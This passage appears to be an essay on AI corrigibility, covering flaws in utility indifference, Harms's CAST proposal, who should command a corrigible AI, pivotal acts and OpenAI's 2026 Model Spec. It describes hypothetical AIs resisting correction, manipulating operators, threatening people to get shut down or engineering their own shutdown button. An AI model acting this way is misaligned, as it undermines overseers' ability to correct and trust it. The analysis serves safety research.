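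But the AI also has no reason to keep the button useful. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but this would take slightly more work. If the machines kept running after a shutdown, the AI would score badly on U_S, but the correction would exactly offset the loss. It therefore won't do the extra work, however dangerous the machines are.

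The other flaw is that the correction can give the AI a reason to have its shutdown button pressed when things go badly. Suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction gives the AI the score it would expect if the button stayed unpressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its expected score is therefore 10, so it builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

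Armstrong proposed another version of indifference that avoids the problem with the machinery, but according to Soares and colleagues it makes an AI act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They also reject two simpler fixes. The first is to make the AI unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure what satisfied them, might study whether opiates or stimulants worked better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The second is to penalise deception, which gives the AI a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

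Even "shut down" is hard to define. If an AI is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane at once could hurt people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the AI running for days.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, is more optimistic and proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI got hold of its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm, and the shutdown would warn people that it had become able to escape their control. The obvious worry is that the AI would frighten people into turning it off (the bottom row of the table). Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. How serious it is probably depends on how easily the AI can reach the button. To get any work out of the AI, people have to keep the button away from it for a while, and during that time it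 has a reason to threaten them.

None of this proves that corrigibility is impossible. Soares and colleagues examined only a few ways of combining two goals, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon the idea of an AI that maximises a score. But their results do show that adding corrigibility to an AI that already has other goals is not simple.

The difficulty of corrigibility is also a problem for anyone who wants to go straight to CEV. In the 2004 essay, the programmers rely on being able to stop the young AI at any point before launch. That requires a correctable AI, and they would still have to get CEV right. The difficulty is therefore a better argument for waiting than for choosing CEV first.

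### Making correction the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, used to think of corrigibility as a collection of good properties that might be incompatible with being an agent. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argues that it is a single, fairly simple property from which obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down follow. CAST, short for "corrigibility as singular target", is the proposal to make this property the AI's only basic goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The model's overriding aim would be to empower particular people, its "principals", to guide, correct and control it.

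The word "singular" matters because an AI that wants both to be corrigible and to cure malaria has a reason to resist when its principals tell it to stop work on malaria. Under CAST, the AI would work on malaria only because its principals wanted it to, so it would have no reason to continue once they changed their minds. For the same reason, Harms thinks it is a mistake to train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest at once, and he considers CAST a better target than CEV.

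Harms also hoped that CAST would make mistakes easier to survive. A slightly wrong version of CEV would probably resist correction, whereas an almost corrigible AI would probably help its principals find its flaws. They could then gradually bring it closer to full corrigibility. But he acknowledged from the start that there might be an opposing effect, because almost any other goal an AI picked up would give it a reason to become less corrigible. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

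He became less hopeful. He had proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility that he thought solved the shutdown problem better than anything he had seen, though he doubted that it captured what he meant. He later wrote in a note added to *0. CAST* that the formalism "failed catastrophically". In November 2025 he published a critique of his own work, in which he also criticized the basin metaphor and his hope of succeeding without a theoretical foundation. He still thought some of the proposal was valuable.

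In reviews below the post, one supporter replied that the mathematics matters little because nobody builds AI by writing down formulas, and that the basin is still an advantage, though weaker and less reliable than the metaphor suggests. Another reviewer thought the flaw in the formalism might be fixable but took the problem with the basin seriously, because an AI that had learned a wrong idea of its principals' power would be hard to retrain. For example, if the AI measured power by wealth and its principals wanted to retrain it to care about something else, it might see the retraining as a plan to make them poorer, and so less powerful.

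Manipulation is probably the hardest part. Suppose an operator is about to approve a plan, and the AI has information that would change her mind. It can inform her by telling her, but it would be manipulating her if it chose the moment when she was most tired or told her only the facts that point one way. An AI that must empower people without manipulating them has to be able to distinguish the two. One reader of Harms's essays doubted that anyone could leave this question to the machines, and Harms agreed that it was the murkiest part of the plan.

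CEV faces nearly the same question, because it has to distinguish between an extrapolation that teaches Fred something and one that brainwashes him. Corrigibility therefore still requires some of this philosophy, but less than CEV does, because the AI has to recognise when it is distorting someone's judgment but doesn't have to work out what eight billion people would think after years of reflection.

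Experiments could help settle how much easier this is, but few people have run any. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, there had been essentially no empirical work on the proposal, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it, and Harms was looking for collaborators.

### Who gives the orders?

If Harms's plan worked perfectly, it would produce an AI that served its principals, whoever they were. CEV was supposed to avoid giving anyone this kind of power. The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's 2004 example could tell a corrigible AI what they wanted without extrapolating anyone's volition.

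Harms warns that corrigible AI is "extremely vulnerable to misuse" and argues that a superintelligent one should answer only to wise representatives, but he doesn't explain in his overview how to choose them. A reviewer who strongly supports the proposal also worries that it might concentrate too much power.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, often heard people object that a small part of humanity should not have so much control over the future. He partly agrees in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks it is morally essential that no small group directly decides how the future should go, and that it would be a tragedy if any society made its present values permanent, as it would have been if the Romans had 2,000 years ago. But he also thinks doing nothing would let somebody destroy the world. He argues that whoever is in charge at the critical moment should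 remove the danger, then leave the question of how the future should go to a process that allows for moral growth.

He deliberately leaves CEV out of the post because, in his experience, many people hear any such plan as coming from just another political faction fighting over the future. He expects that anyone who thinks seriously about how a small group could use such power decently will reinvent some of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas.

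Soares gives several reasons to expect the handover to go well. With the danger gone, people could take as long as they needed. Researchers have already thought about how to pass on the decision. Anyone able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he thinks such people are more likely to want to give up the power. He also says the serious alignment researchers he knows take equality and moral humility for granted.

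The first reason is good, but the others depend on who is in charge. A company's directors or a government could take control of an AI that careful researchers had built, as Hibbard predicted in 2005. People who are good at aligning machines may also be unwilling to give up power, and even those who sincerely intend to give it up may change their minds once they have it.

Soares guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would lead to much the same result as extrapolating humanity's, perhaps because his extrapolated self would choose to extrapolate everyone. If that were true of most people, it would matter much less who was in charge. But this would apply only if the people in charge ran CEV on themselves, whereas a corrigible AI follows the wishes its principals have now.

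A commenter objected to Soares's whole picture, arguing that no procedure is neutral. Someone has to decide what counts as a human value and how to extrapolate people, and there are many ways to extrapolate, just as there are many ways to extend a train line past its last station. The commenter accepted this as long as people admitted it. In the commenter's example, the preferences that end up governing the galaxy might come from workers a company paid online to label data.

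A defender of the post replied that people's reflective views would probably converge on the questions that matter most, such as whether slavery is wrong. They might never agree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but they wouldn't need to. The defender also compared morality to chess, where two people can discuss the same rules and one of them can be mistaken. Both points address disagreement between people, but the commenter was more worried that two reasonable ways of extrapolating the same people would give different results. Whoever chose between them would then have at least some influence on the outcome.

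### Who would enforce the promise?

Someone would also have to hold the operators of the first AI to any promise to run CEV later. In Arbital's example, Alice, Bob and Carol agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that nobody has built yet, but Dennis and Evelyn may have made no promise themselves.

They could break the agreement in good faith. They might believe that CEV needed another ten years of research, and still believe it ten years later. In the meantime they would have to use the AI, if only to stop others from building one, and they would in effect be governing the world.

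The AI itself can't enforce the promise. If it is corrigible, it will help Dennis and Evelyn change its instructions, including any instruction to hold them to CEV. The designers could make that one instruction permanent, but the AI would then be a Sovereign on that point, and nobody could correct a mistake in the wording.

A better option might be to divide control, so that the AI accepts a major order only if several people all approve. If seven people each had an independent 20% chance of going along with a plan to seize power, the chance that all seven would do so is 0.2⁷, or 1 in 78,125. Real people would talk to one another and could share what they gained, so the true chance would be much higher. Although divided control can prevent terrible uses of an AI, it can't make people keep a promise to implement CEV, because any one of the seven could block it for good.

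This seems to me the most serious objection to putting a limited AI first. Safety is still a good reason to start with a limited task, but people outside the project have little reason to treat a promise of CEV as protection unless they have some power over the people who made that promise.

### Is the pivotal act too dangerous?

A pivotal act could also do harm before anyone broke a promise. If a company's AI burned every GPU in the world, it would be attacking the property of nearly every government, and one with nuclear weapons might retaliate before learning why. The plan could be dangerous even if nobody carried it out, because rivals who knew a group was preparing a pivotal act would have a reason to hurry, steal its work or strike first.

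Soares replies that somebody will have to act because the world has no competent international effort to manage AGI. He would like one but does not think it is attainable, and he expects that a committee would do the job badly. He supports more modest attempts at coordination. He also thinks the group should make no lasting decisions about the future until the danger is over, which would limit what it decides for everyone else.

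This reply is stronger the less likely the alternatives are to work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will agree to stop dangerous projects, but only a 4% chance if companies are preparing pivotal acts, and that a pivotal act has a 5% chance of working if governments fail to agree. Preparing one then gives a total chance of success of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.8%, which is worse than the 10% chance without it. If the chance of an agreement without it were only 1%, preparing the act would be better. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who agree about the danger of AGI can still disagree about pivotal acts.

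Harms would prefer the world to stop making AI more capable until safety science catches up, and he offers CAST to people who are going to build AGI anyway. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) restates Harms's argument for a wider audience. It too presents corrigibility as a way to gain time during a period of acute risk, and it leaves open whether corrigibility makes sense in the long term. Yudkowsky also now puts an international halt first, so the limited AI has become a second choice even for people who prefer it to CEV.

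### What developers have chosen

The companies that build the most capable models are already deciding how those models should behave, while this argument continues. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

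Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command with the company at the top. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This is one answer to the question of who the principals are.

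The new Spec asks models to behave in many ways like a corrigible AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed a new section that tells models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report any evidence that they are misaligned. Models also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. This resembles Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible AI build only corrigible successors, which their indifferent AI failed to meet.

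The Spec also asks models to control their side effects, which is roughly the purpose of the impact penalty for a Task AGI. But OpenAI moved this rule down to a level where users can override it. Mowshowitz was sad about the change, although according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it made no practical difference. Models must still treat their side effects as real, even in what seems to be a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

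The Spec also involves some extrapolation. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or more time to think. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. Yudkowsky would call this a short-distance extrapolation, like knowing that Fred would want box B.

The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or what future society should choose. A model may use its prediction of what a user would want to help the user reflect, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted friends to follow this rule, but not a very powerful AI, so he objected to the genie that warns Fred and then grants his dangerous wish. OpenAI's models are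 supposed to refuse some dangerous requests because of fixed safety boundaries and foreseeable harm, not because they predict that a wiser user would want them to.

OpenAI also rejects CEV's larger ambition. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal as a company, not something its models should pursue on their own initiative. A Sovereign running CEV would pursue that goal on its own initiative.

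The Spec does not describe a Task AGI, though, since OpenAI's models do many kinds of work for the public. It does not describe CAST either, because faithfulness is only one of five values, and Mowshowitz points out that they frequently conflict. By Harms's reasoning, each of the other four could give a model a reason to resist correction. A model that cared about minimising harm might decide that stopping halfway through a job would hurt someone. The Spec requires it to accept correction anyway, but this helps only if training produces a model that follows the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it and is looking for new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

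The same article compares the update to Anthropic's approach of guiding its Claude models with a written constitution. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's document is mostly principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the new Spec may have widened this difference. An emphasis on character has something in common with the hope behind CEV, since people would be relying on the AI's own good judgment in situations that no rule foresaw. But CEV would derive that judgment from the extrapolated wishes of all living people, whereas a company writes the constitution and trains the model on it.

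The reviewer who worried that CAST would concentrate power could imagine the constitutional approach producing a better world if alignment is not too hard and no single AI dominates. An AI with a good character might refuse to help its owners seize power, while a perfectly corrigible AI would help them. But an AI whose character was subtly wrong might refuse to let its owners correct it.
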